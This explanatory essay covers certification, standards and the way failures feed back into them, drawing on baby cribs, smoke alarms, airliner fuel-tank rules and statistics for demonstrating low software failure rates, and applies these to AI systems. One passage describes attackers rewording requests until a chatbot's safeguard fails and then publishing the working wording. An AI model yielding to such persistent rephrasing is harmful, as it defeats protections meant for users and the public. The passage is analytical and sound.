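# Certification and standards for AI systems, and how operational experience changes them

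## What a standard and a certificate are, and how experience can change them

Certification is a written statement by an independent body or authority that something meets a set of requirements. Buyers, insurers and regulators rely on such statements for aircraft, medical devices, electrical goods and many other things they cannot examine themselves. The requirements usually come from a standard, which is a written and agreed set of requirements or methods against which someone can check a product, process or organisation. Standards change over time, partly because products that met them later fail in use. Lawmakers and companies have begun to apply standards and certification to artificial intelligence. It is an open question whether a certificate for an AI system can be dependable, and whether failures of AI systems will lead to changes in the standards behind it.

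### Who writes, who checks and who checks the checkers

Baby cribs are a simple product, but regulating them involves all the usual parties. In the United States, a private organisation, ASTM International, writes the technical standard for full-size cribs, known as F1169. The standard is voluntary on its own, but becomes binding when a federal agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), adopts it into regulation. CPSC sometimes makes a standard stricter when adopting it. *Safety Standards for Full-Size Baby Cribs and Non-Full-Size Baby Cribs* (CPSC, 2010) adopted the ASTM text with two stricter modifications for full-size cribs.

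A standard's requirements can concern performance or design. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explain the difference with a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand, whereas a design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge and diameter. They prefer performance standards where possible, because those leave the maker free to find a better pipe. The crib rules contain both kinds of requirement. They set strength tests for the slats, and since 2011 they have also ruled out the traditional drop-side crib, in which one side slides down.

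Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that something meets a standard or rule, whoever carries it out. For cribs, the main procedure is a laboratory test. Under CPSC's *Lab Accreditation* rules, the laboratory must hold accreditation, which is official recognition that a testing laboratory or certifying body is competent to do its work. An accreditation body checks the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories, examining its technical skill and its protection from commercial pressure.

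Accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with a further international standard, and staff from similar bodies may assess them as peers, Carnahan and Phelps explain. The chain of oversight therefore has no final authority at the top. On 1 January 2026, a single organisation replaced the two international associations that had run the arrangements under which these bodies recognise each other's work, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026).

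Who carries out an assessment matters as much as the test. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international vocabulary, distinguishes the first party, who provides the product, from the second party, who has a user's interest in it, and the third party, who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. A first party's statement of conformity is called a declaration, and only a third party's statement is called a certification. A consultant who works under the provider's control still counts as the first party, even if they belong to a separate company.

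Cribs fall between the two. US law requires the maker or importer to issue a "Children's Product Certificate", which is a declaration in the international vocabulary, but it must be based on tests by an accepted outside laboratory. As an exception, CPSC can accept a laboratory that the maker owns if the laboratory has a "firewall" against the maker's influence and a confidential way to report attempts to exert it. Carnahan and Phelps regard plain self-declaration as suitable where a non-conforming product would do little harm, where penalties deter abuse, or where someone can easily take bad products off the market.

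### What exactly the certificate covers

A certificate may concern a product, a process, an organisation or a person, and these kinds of certificate are easily confused. Aviation keeps them separate. *Continued Operational Safety*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that the agency approves an aircraft's design, separately approves the manufacturer's production system, and certifies the repair stations that maintain the aircraft as well as individual pilots, mechanics and dispatchers. Even a well-designed aircraft is unsafe if it is badly built or maintained by an untrained mechanic.

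Certificates for organisations are usually based on a management-system standard, which sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes rather than how well its product performs. The best known is ISO 9001, for quality management. An auditor who certifies a crib factory to ISO 9001 confirms that the factory has procedures for controlling quality and follows them, but does not test how much load the crib's slats can bear. The same limit applies to the management-system certificates that AI companies now obtain.

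A product certificate gives assurance that the requirements were met, which is less than many buyers suppose. ISO/IEC add that this assurance is not in itself a legal guarantee. The issuing body can also suspend or withdraw the certificate. Above all, a certificate's value depends on how good its requirements are. Between 2007 and the end of 2010, CPSC issued 46 recalls covering more than 11 million cribs (a recall is the correction or removal of products already in use because of a defect or violation). Only seven of those recalls were for violations of the federal crib rules, and the other 39 were for dangerous defects that did not violate them.

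### The feedback loop

A standard that misses hazards can improve if news of failures reaches the people who write it. That takes six steps, which together form a feedback loop.

| Step | What can stop it |
|---|---|
| 1. An event in use | Nobody notices it, or people put it down to the user |
| 2. A report | Those who know do not tell the maker or the authorities |
| 3. An investigation | Nobody examines the product or establishes the cause |
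| 4. A correction of products in use | The fix reaches one product and not others with the same fault |
| 5. A changed standard | The lesson never enters the written requirements |
| 6. A review of earlier approvals | The new requirement binds only new products |

The event may be an incident, which caused harm or broke a set limit in use or testing, or a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not. Makers and regulators can wait for reports of such events or look for them through post-market monitoring, the systematic collection of evidence on a product after it is sold.

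Almost every step went wrong in the case of the drop-side cribs made by Simplicity, a Pennsylvania company. The Chicago Tribune reconstructed the case in an article that the Sun Journal carried in September 2007. CPSC received the first complaint about the drop rail on Simplicity's best-selling model in July 2003. When an investigator went looking for the crib five months later, the owner had already returned it to the shop. Simplicity's customer service told him that every case it knew of came from parents assembling the crib wrongly. Once a maker blames failures on user error, they stop looking like evidence about the product, even though a side that parents can easily fit upside down is arguably a design fault.

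In February 2004 a mother reported a near miss in which the rail came away from the crib with her five-month-old daughter inside. She also called the company and, by her account, was told it was "no big deal". Other parents made similar reports over the following year. In April 2005 a nine-month-old boy in California slipped through the gap beside a detached rail and suffocated.

The coroner's office notified CPSC promptly, but the investigation failed to identify the crib. The sheriff was holding it as evidence, and the federal investigator filed his report without waiting to examine it. He took the maker to be Graco, whose brand name was on the crib, but found no matching model on Graco's website. On 29 July 2005 a superior reviewed the report and entered "UNKNOWN" for the model number. As a result, CPSC did not connect the death to the complaints it already had about the same crib. The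 investigator did not go back to find the crib until September 2007, after the Tribune had made inquiries. The family sued, and the company settled on condition that the terms stay sealed. In November 2006 a six-month-old died in another Simplicity model.

CPSC's *About 1 Million Simplicity Cribs Recalled* (2007) is dated 21 September, about 29 months after the first of these deaths and only after the Tribune, which was outside the official system, had begun asking questions. It is hard to say how much longer the correction would have taken without the newspaper.

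The recall covered one company's cribs and one type of rail hardware, and traditional drop-sides remained legal. The federal crib rules dated from 1973 and 1976, and CPSC had last amended them in 1982. In December 1996 it had started work on a rule about a different crib hazard, slats that come loose, but it ended that work in July 2010 without issuing the rule because the coming standard would cover the problem. An act of Congress in August 2008 finally led to a new standard by ordering CPSC to write new rules for infant products. In late 2009 CPSC's chairman asked industry for help. According to ASTM International's *ASTM Crib Safety Standards Approved for Inclusion in U.S. CPSC Ruling*, the task was to work through incident data and recent recalls with CPSC staff and find the hazards that the existing standards missed.

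By then the staff also had 3,584 reports about cribs, which a pilot monitoring system had gathered from November 2007 to April 2010. The reports involving full-size cribs, or cribs of unknown size, included 147 deaths. CPSC attributed 35 of these to structural problems, and 18 of the 35 to drop-side failures. Most of the 147 had nothing to do with the crib's structure or design, which is one reason a count of deaths without investigations would have been a poor guide to what the standard should say. The reports could reveal a pattern of failure but not how often cribs fail, because, as CPSC warned, they were not an estimate of all crib incidents.

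The Commission approved the new standard in December 2010, and it took effect on 28 June 2011. CPSC (2010) linked detaching drop-sides to at least 32 infant deaths since 2000.

The last step went unusually well. Standards for other infant products under the same act apply only to items made or imported after the standards take effect. Congress made an exception for cribs. From June 2011 no shop could sell a non-compliant crib, new or used, and child-care centres and hotels had until 28 December 2012 to replace theirs. The duty fell only on those who supply cribs to others, so families could go on using the old cribs they had.

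Smoke alarms are closer to the normal pattern. NIST's *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires* reports that in 2016 NIST tested 45 alarms of the older generation, and none could pass the newest edition of UL 217, the US smoke-alarm standard. That edition dated from 2015 but took effect only on 30 June 2024. There was a good reason for part of the delay. Lee (2019), in *Industry File Review*, a letter giving the views of CPSC staff, supported a first postponement because makers had to redesign every model and have each one certified again. Even now the edition applies only to newly made alarms, and no law requires households to replace the old ones at once.

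Certifiers review their earlier approvals when a standard changes. In its *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2026), the testing company Intertek tells manufacturers that it will withdraw any smoke-alarm approval not updated to the latest revision by 14 January 2029. But this review covers only an alarm model's approval and does not remove alarms already installed.

### Five conditions for a shared certificate

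A test report that only the maker reads can be as informal as the maker likes, but a certificate that strangers will rely on has to meet five conditions, each of which is harder to meet for AI systems.

A certificate must describe a defined object. A full-size crib has an interior of 28 by 52⅜ inches, give or take five-eighths of an inch, and CPSC's *Full Size Baby Cribs* guidance requires a permanent label with the model and the month of manufacture. A general-purpose AI model has no single intended use. The same model may draft contracts, answer medical questions and operate other software. The company that deploys it also adds instructions, filters and connections to other tools, so users interact with more than the model. An assessor has to decide which uses, and which parts of the deployed system, the certificate describes.

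The requirement must be measurable. Carnahan and Phelps ask for standards that are precise, allow objective verification and cover every characteristic that matters to the purpose. They point out that a standard covering a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element does not establish that the pot is electrically safe. For a slat, the measurement is a load. An AI system may be required to refuse dangerous requests or to avoid misleading its users, but its behaviour can shift with the wording of a question, the earlier conversation or the tools available. Any set of test questions samples only a small part of that range.

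The assessor also has to be competent and independent. Laboratories that test cribs can show competence because the test methods are settled and an accreditation body can watch them work. Many methods for testing AI are new, and assessing a general-purpose system may require expertise in medicine, computer security and chemistry at once. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have much of the relevant knowledge and control access to those models, so an outside assessor may depend on the goodwill of the company it is assessing.

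If others recognise a product's certificate, its maker doesn't have to repeat the same test for every customer and country. UKAS, the British accreditation body, repeats the accreditation world's slogan for this, "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Recognition is easier when a product does the same job everywhere. A hospital has little reason to accept a certificate that an AI system earned in a customer-service trial, even if the underlying model is identical. Differences between legal systems also limit recognition. The European Union relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, following it creates a legal presumption of compliance, but only under EU law.

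Finally, there must be a rule for what happens when the product changes. A crib changes little after it leaves the factory, apart from wear and occasional assembly mistakes, so CPSC can use the date of manufacture to decide which edition of the standard applies. Certifiers can also use surveillance, which means repeating some of the checks at intervals, for instance on samples bought in shops. An AI developer can change a system already in use several times a year, often under the same product name, and a deploying company can alter its behaviour by rewriting the instructions without touching the model. Requiring a full new assessment for every change would leave the certificate out of date while each assessment was done, but if no change required one, the certificate would soon describe a system no longer in use. Corrections raise the same difficulty, because a software recall is often an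 update, which changes the certified product and may introduce a new fault while fixing the old one.

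## How much failure-free operation is needed to show that failures are rare

A laboratory can measure the strength of a crib slat by loading it until it breaks. Requirements for software, including AI systems, often set a maximum failure rate instead, such as a number of failures per hour, per mile or per conversation. An assessor has to infer the actual rate from a record of tests or use, and even a record with no failures supports only a limited claim about it.

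### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with the same small probability p each time someone uses it, and that one use has no effect on the next. It gets through a single use with probability 1 − p, and through n uses in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n uses without a failure, an assessor can ask how large p could be before so clean a record became implausible. The usual convention draws the line at a 5% chance, so the largest plausible p is the one that solves

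(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The rule also works with hours, because a system with a constant failure rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/t. Drug researchers apply it to side effects that no trial patient suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, it could still affect up to one patient in 1,000.

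The result is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one test in 20 would finish without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, a single failure during the test raises the 3 to about 4.7, so the test must run more than 50% longer to support the same claim.

The best-known strict target comes from civil aviation, which allows critical equipment less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that 1,000 aircraft meeting this target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, showing that equipment meets the target takes three billion failure-free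 hours, which is about 340,000 years for one unit running continuously, or 340 years for a thousand units.

To show that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in at most one conversation in a million, a developer needs three million test conversations without a failure. A large developer could run that many. But a service that only just met this target would still fail ten times a day if it handled ten million conversations daily. The developer might well want a stricter target, and making the target ten times stricter makes the test ten times longer.

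### Why testing cannot establish the rarest failures in advance

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

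Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut. Programs usually fail less often as programmers remove bugs, and statisticians had built models to extrapolate that improvement. In one experiment, removing six bugs cut a program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. Butler and Finelli extended the trend to the flight target and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs. Finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

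Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the testing of a command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total time on test grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults take longer to find because they rarely cause failures. A fix can also introduce a new fault, with no limit to how bad it might be.

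Their own calculation used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. An observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a system run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion hours of failure-free observation. Strong prior evidence could make up for a shorter observation, but the obvious sources of it are weak. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next system is unsuccessful is still one in 12.

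One option is to depend less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British nuclear guidance that barred anyone from assuming that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant also needed separate safety mechanisms. Airliners achieve extremely low failure rates, which the sociologist John Downer attributes largely to long service experience with designs that change slowly.

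Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system faces one decision a day and a tester can run each decision in a tenth of a second, even their flight target takes only 1.3 years of testing. Chatbots are closer to this exception than flight controls are, since a developer can run thousands of conversations at once. The hard part is then judging the answers. If a person needs two minutes to judge each conversation, three million of them take 100,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work. Software can do the judging, but then its mistakes matter too. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), written 20 years after their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the judging had become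 more important as a result. They also said that, contrary to a common misreading, they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence someone can practically collect.

In 2016 the RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock applied similar arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads had seen 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars matched that rate would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour. Showing that they were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years. Those times reflect the small fleets of 2016, and Waymo's cars have since covered roughly 275 million miles without a driver. For reported crashes of any severity, which are far more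 common than deaths, 1.6 million crash-free miles would have been enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that uncertainty about deaths would remain when the cars went on sale. They recommended rules designed to change, with safety requirements revised after pilot studies and scheduled reviews.

### Same conditions, and every failure noticed

The rule of three holds only if future use resembles the use that produced the record. Reliability depends on the environment as well as the product. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of operating systems, which are much more reliable at some sites than at others. Three million failure-free conversations about cooking and travel are little evidence of how reliably a chatbot answers questions about medication. A million slight variations on one question also provide less evidence than a million independent tests, because a model that handles one variation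 well is likely to handle most of the others well.

Somebody must also notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. If users or monitors catch only one failure in ten, a clean record of n uses supports an upper limit of 30/n on the failure rate, rather than 3/n. The share of failures missed is usually unknown. For example, a bank customer who receives a wrong but fluent answer about a fee may never find out that it was wrong.

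Even a complete count of failures can mislead if it omits their type. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. They show that when a log records only that a failure happened, even an assessor who tries to be cautious may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Recording the type takes work because the car stops safely after an unnecessary intervention, just as it does after a necessary one. Analysts therefore have to reconstruct what would have happened if the monitor had let the car continue.

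### What a new version inherits

Strictly, n returns to zero when the software changes. If 1,000 devices run around the clock and receive an update every month, each version collects about 720,000 hours before the next replaces it. The rule alone can then never support a claim better than about one failure in 240,000 hours for the version in use, however many years the devices run. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that for driverless cars, evidence for a reliability claim must come from the version the claim is about, and every version needs some road testing of its own.

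Engineers call an attempt to reuse an older record a "proven in use" argument. IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, accepts this argument only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think this is too strict. A small change can ruin reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though it is hard to say how much less relevant it has become.

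The answer depends on why people believe that the new version is no worse than the old one. The argument is strong if the only change is an added, independent safety monitor that can only make the system act more safely, since the new system should then fail only in situations where the old one would have failed too. It is weaker if programmers have fixed known bugs, because fixes sometimes create others. It is weaker still if the belief rests on a better development process, because a good process can sometimes produce a worse system. Applied to AI, this reasoning favours a separate filter that can only block a chatbot's answers, at least where the failure is a dangerous answer. Retraining the model gives no such assurance because it may change previously safe responses.

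Conservative Bayesian inference quantifies such arguments. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. The conservative version requires only a few defensible statements, such as "we are 90% sure that the failure probability is below one in 10,000". It then gives the worst result that any prior consistent with those statements could produce.

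Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, apply the method to a replacement system. Suppose the old system is known to fail once in a million demands, and an assessor is 99% confident that the new one is no worse. The remaining 1% allows for a system that fails on every demand, so before any tests the worst-case failure probability is just over 1%, some 10,000 times that of the old system. Tests quickly exclude the most extreme possibilities. Under their formula, 1,000 failure-free demands reduce the worst case to about five in a million. If the assessor starts with only 90% confidence, the same tests reduce it to about 40 in a million. The old system's record is valuable, but nearly all its value depends on a judgement about the change.

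Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's record as the starting belief about the new one. This is optimistic even when everyone is certain that the new system is better. An improvement might turn an obvious fault, which tests would have exposed, into a rare one that they miss. A test without failures would then be less reassuring than before.

Staged release uses the same mathematics to limit harm while evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on driverless cars, in which a company starts with limited operation and expands it as safe driving strengthens the prediction for the next period. The company still takes a risk at each stage, but a smaller one than if it had released the whole fleet at once.

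### A 2026 proposal for certifying AI by sampling

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certificate based on a failure rate. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations the system must withstand, such as glare on a camera lens or different phrasing of a question. Then an assessor samples the system's behaviour without looking inside it, and issues a certificate only if an upper bound on the failure rate is below the authority's figure. A later test against the same figures can confirm or refute the certificate, which is an advantage over documents that describe only how a company manages risk. Levy and Perl say no major jurisdiction has yet set such figures.

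The sampling uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes one input that the system classifies correctly, makes many small random changes to it, and records the system's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer each time. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (bell curve), transforming them first if necessary, and uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's score would cross a set threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to differ from the true average.

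RoMA can use the fitted curve to estimate the probability of failures that never appeared in the sample, which simple counting cannot do. But the estimate depends on the curve being accurate at its far edge. A one-in-a-billion failure lies about six standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution, where a sample of a few thousand has no points, so checking that the scores look normal provides almost no evidence about that region. Levy and Perl cite a comparison on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks in which RoMA came within 1% of exact results. That is impressive for common failures, but a 1% error is ten million times larger than a one-in-a-billion target.

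The margin of error is a bigger obstacle. Levy and Perl use a car's automatic emergency braking as their example and adopt aviation's target failure rate of one in a billion per hour. They note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size for 99% confidence, but they don't give the number, which is about 2.3 billion billion even if the estimated failure rate is zero. Counting failures and applying the 99% version of the rule of three would take 4.6 billion failure-free samples. The example also mixes units, because the target is per hour and the test measures failures per altered image. If the camera supplied ten images a second and one misread image counted as a failure, the limit per image would have to be 36,000 times lower. Levy and Perl call the example a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for a braking system.

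For language models, the scores often failed the normality check when researchers introduced random typing errors. RoMA's estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact answers in the cases they could check, but Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee no longer holds. One remedy they suggest is to narrow the certificate to variations where the scores pass the check, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. The certificate would then not cover the typing errors that real users make.

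Under the proposal, the assessor samples the new version against the same limits after any material update. Because the procedure is automatic, a regulator needs no access to the model's internals. The proposal does not define a material update, and the old version's record does not count towards the new version's assessment. The certificate does not cover inputs outside the agreed range. A separate monitor must recognise those inputs and switch the system to a safe fallback, such as bringing a car to a stop, so separate evidence is needed that the monitor works.

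Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks, which are much of the danger for a chatbot. Their method, like the rule of three, assumes that failures occur at random, but an attacker keeps rewording a request until something works. If one wording in a million defeats a safeguard, ordinary users may almost never type it. Once an attacker finds and publishes it, though, anyone can use it every time.

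## How service experience changes the certification of airliners

The FAA certifies airliners against a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, although by the rule of three no test programme can confirm that rate before delivery. Most designs have nevertheless been about as reliable in service as their certificates implied. Aviation also has an official procedure for every step of the feedback loop from service experience to certification, so people who want to certify other dangerous technologies often cite it as a model.

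### From type certificate to amended rule

A new airliner design needs a type certificate from the FAA. A derivative of an older design needs only an amended one, according to the National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998), a review the FAA commissioned. To get the certificate, the manufacturer prepares a safety assessment of how the aircraft's systems could fail and how severe and likely each failure would be. No single failure may bring the aircraft down, however unlikely. A combination of failures that would do so must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at about one in a billion.

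Once the aircraft is in service, manufacturers and airlines must report certain failures, malfunctions and defects. However, the FAA's *Commercial Airplane Certification Process Study* (2002) observed that reporting duties often begin only after an accident, so the reports help explain that accident but not prevent a different one.

Voluntary schemes fill some of the gaps. In 1992 American Airlines started an incident-reporting programme that became a prototype for others. Some airlines analyse flight-recorder data from ordinary flights, which can reveal, for example, that pilots often land from an unstable approach. The FAA and NASA also run confidential reporting systems. People who report their own errors through such schemes get some protection from punishment. An FAA rule of June 2001 protects most of the information that airlines submit voluntarily from public disclosure.

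A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order them. US law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to resist its findings.

To correct aircraft already in use, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. Airlines must carry out the inspection, repair or change of procedure that the directive prescribes, whereas they can decline a manufacturer's safety recommendation. The FAA can issue a directive before any accident occurs. It issued one, for example, after mechanics routinely inspecting a Boeing 747 found that the main nut on an engine-mounting pin had backed off as far as its secondary fastening. For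 engine faults, the FAA and manufacturers use a method from the early 1990s that sets a limit on accident risk and calculates how long the fleet can fly uncorrected without exceeding it.

When many designs share a hazard, the FAA can amend the certification rules. The National Research Council found that such changes typically come from lessons learned in service. For each new rule, the FAA has to decide whether it also covers aircraft already flying and older designs still in production.

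### TWA 800 and two fuel-tank rules

On 17 July 1996 a Boeing 747 operating as TWA flight 800 exploded shortly after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Safety Report on the Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes* (2006), fuel vapour had ignited in the centre wing tank, which sat above equipment that heated it. Investigators could not be certain what ignited the vapour, but the most likely cause was a short circuit outside the tank that sent excessive voltage through the fuel gauge wiring.

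There had been warnings. Fuel tanks had exploded on an Iranian Air Force 747 in 1976 and on a Philippine Airlines 737 in 1990. In 1989 a bomb on an Avianca 727 had punctured the centre tank and ignited the vapour inside. Investigators found that the bomb blast had left the aircraft structurally sound and that the burning vapour had destroyed it.

Regulators and manufacturers had always assumed that fuel tanks contained flammable vapour, and they relied on keeping out every ignition source. In 1996 the NTSB recommended reducing the vapour as well. The FAA replied in 1997 that this would be a major change in design philosophy and that the technology cost too much. In 1998 an advisory committee estimated the cost at more than $20 billion. The FAA instead issued directives against individual ignition sources, and in October 1999 it proposed a wider rule.

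The NTSB announced its findings in August 2000 and called the reliance on preventing ignition "fundamentally flawed". It also doubted the calculations used to support this approach. At the NTSB's request, Boeing had produced a fault tree, a diagram used to calculate the chance of an accident from component failure rates. When the NTSB and NASA reviewed it, some of those rates looked too low.

The first new rule, the FAA's *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review, Flammability Reduction* (2001), came out on 7 May, two months after another fuel tank explosion, on a Thai Airways 737 in Bangkok. It required manufacturers to re-examine existing designs for ignition sources, but only new designs had to limit flammable vapour or survive its ignition. Airlines had until December 2004 to adopt the resulting maintenance instructions. The FAA's *Fuel Tank Safety Compliance Extension (Final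 Rule) and Aging Airplane Program Update* (2004) gave them four more years.

In May 2002 the FAA announced a prototype inerting system, which lowers the oxygen in a fuel tank until the vapour cannot burn. The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) lists ignition sources that the design reviews had missed. On the Airbus A320, a loose screw could fall into the electrical windings of a fuel pump. Mechanics had left the cover off a vent hole in a Boeing 777's tank, and the aircraft flew for more than 30 days before anyone noticed.

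One correction, the protective sleeving that the FAA required around fuel-pump wires, apparently created a new danger. The sleeving wore out early, and in May 2006 the wing tank of a 727 fitted with it exploded on the ground in Bangalore. The FAA concluded that it was unlikely ever to find every ignition source, which is close to what the NTSB had told it in 2000.

The second rule, proposed in November 2005 and published on 21 July 2008, therefore dealt with the vapour. It set a performance requirement and did not mandate inerting. The two rules reached different aircraft:

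| Aircraft | 2001 rule | 2008 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Already in service | Review of the design for ignition sources, and new maintenance instructions | Retrofit of about 2,700 Airbus and Boeing passenger jets built since 1991, over nine years |
| Newly built to an existing design | The same review and instructions, with no limit on vapour | Protection against vapour explosions within two years, on about 2,300 aircraft entering US passenger service |
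| New designs | No ignition sources even after failures, plus a means to minimise vapour or survive its ignition | A numerical limit on exposure to flammable vapour |

Claims Journal's *New Air Safety Rule Aims to Prevent Airplane Fuel Tank Explosions* (2008) reports the nine-year schedule. The schedule did not cover aircraft as old as the one that exploded, which had entered service in 1971. Under the FAA's *14 CFR Part 26* (2008), manufacturers also did not have to develop a retrofit for aircraft designed solely for cargo. The requirement to control vapour in existing designs came 12 years after the accident, and the deadline for airlines to finish the retrofit was about 21 years after it.

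Cost explains much of the delay. By 2008 inerting had become far cheaper than the early estimates, and the FAA expected the rule to prevent one or two accidents over 35 years. Nobody will be able to confirm that benefit soon, because on the FAA's estimate, a decade without such an accident would have been more likely than not even without the rule.

### Does the safety come from tests or from experience?

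Officially, the FAA knows that an airliner is reliable because the manufacturer has tested the parts and calculated how often they could fail together. The sociologist John Downer thinks this explains very little. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) begins with how engineers use redundancy to get around the limits of testing. If a component has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing during some period, two independent ones have a one-in-100-million chance of both failing, and testers need to measure only the first figure.

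The multiplication is valid only if the components fail independently. Birds fly in flocks, so a strike on one engine makes a strike on another more likely, and an engine that explodes can damage the rest of the aircraft. The tests raise doubts too. Testers fire freshly killed birds into an engine from a cannon to check that it can withstand them, but experts still dispute which birds to use, how many and at what speed. Small doubts like these are tolerable in most engineering, but not when the claim is one failure in a billion hours.

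Yet the FAA's predictions have usually come true. Downer argues that the FAA really bases them on how earlier airliners performed, rather than on tests. Each new airliner differs so little from its predecessors that regulators can satisfy themselves that the changes do no harm and expect a similar result. He calls the industry's reluctance to change "design stability". It makes old service records relevant to new aircraft and keeps the findings of past investigations useful. After the loss of two Comet jets in 1953 and 1954, for instance, investigators learned that the corners of rectangular windows concentrated stress, which pressure tests had failed to reveal. Many such lessons would be useless for a very different kind of design.

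Concorde is his main evidence that experience does not transfer. Its speed required a new wing shape, special alloys and an unusual cruising altitude. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, one of which ended in a fatal crash near Paris in July 2000. A single crash is little basis for estimating a failure rate, but if Concorde's rate had been one crash per million flights, the chance of any crash in 50,000 would have been only about 5%.

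Conventional airliners have also changed. Many now use fly-by-wire controls, which replace mechanical links to the pilot with electronic signals, and composite materials in place of metal. Downer answers that military aircraft had already used both for decades. This only partly answers the objection, because he also describes military aircraft as orders of magnitude less reliable than airliners. Their record could reveal gross faults but could not show that a technology was reliable enough for passengers. He acknowledges research by Slayton and Spinardi in which many aviation engineers regarded composites as a radical innovation, but he takes this as a sign of how conservative the industry is. His reasoning risks being circular, because no airliner could count against the theory if every successful innovation is classed as a small one.

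The Boeing 787, whose fuselage and wings are largely composite, partly supports Downer's argument. On 16 January 2013 the FAA grounded it by airworthiness directive, nine days after the first of two failures of its lithium-ion batteries, a type not used for the same purpose on earlier airliners. The directive came far sooner than the fuel-tank rules had, perhaps because the danger was obvious and confined to one model.

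A stable design can also carry a hidden fault for decades. In April 1988 an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 flying as Aloha Airlines 243, and a flight attendant died. The designers had divided the metal skin into small panels so that any tear would stop after releasing the cabin pressure. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) calls this an "epistemic accident", meaning one caused by a well-founded but wrong engineering belief. He expects such accidents more often in highly innovative systems. The 737, though, was a 1967 design, and the damage came from corrosion and metal fatigue that had built up over years of use, so the record of younger aircraft could not have revealed it. A change can also be dangerous even when the new aircraft closely resembles the old one, as the crashes of the 737 MAX, a later derivative, showed.

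Design stability is therefore better seen as a condition for learning from experience than as a source of safety. AI developers could adopt confidential reporting, independent investigations and mandatory corrections, but design stability would be much harder to copy because they change their models so often.

### What three official reviews found

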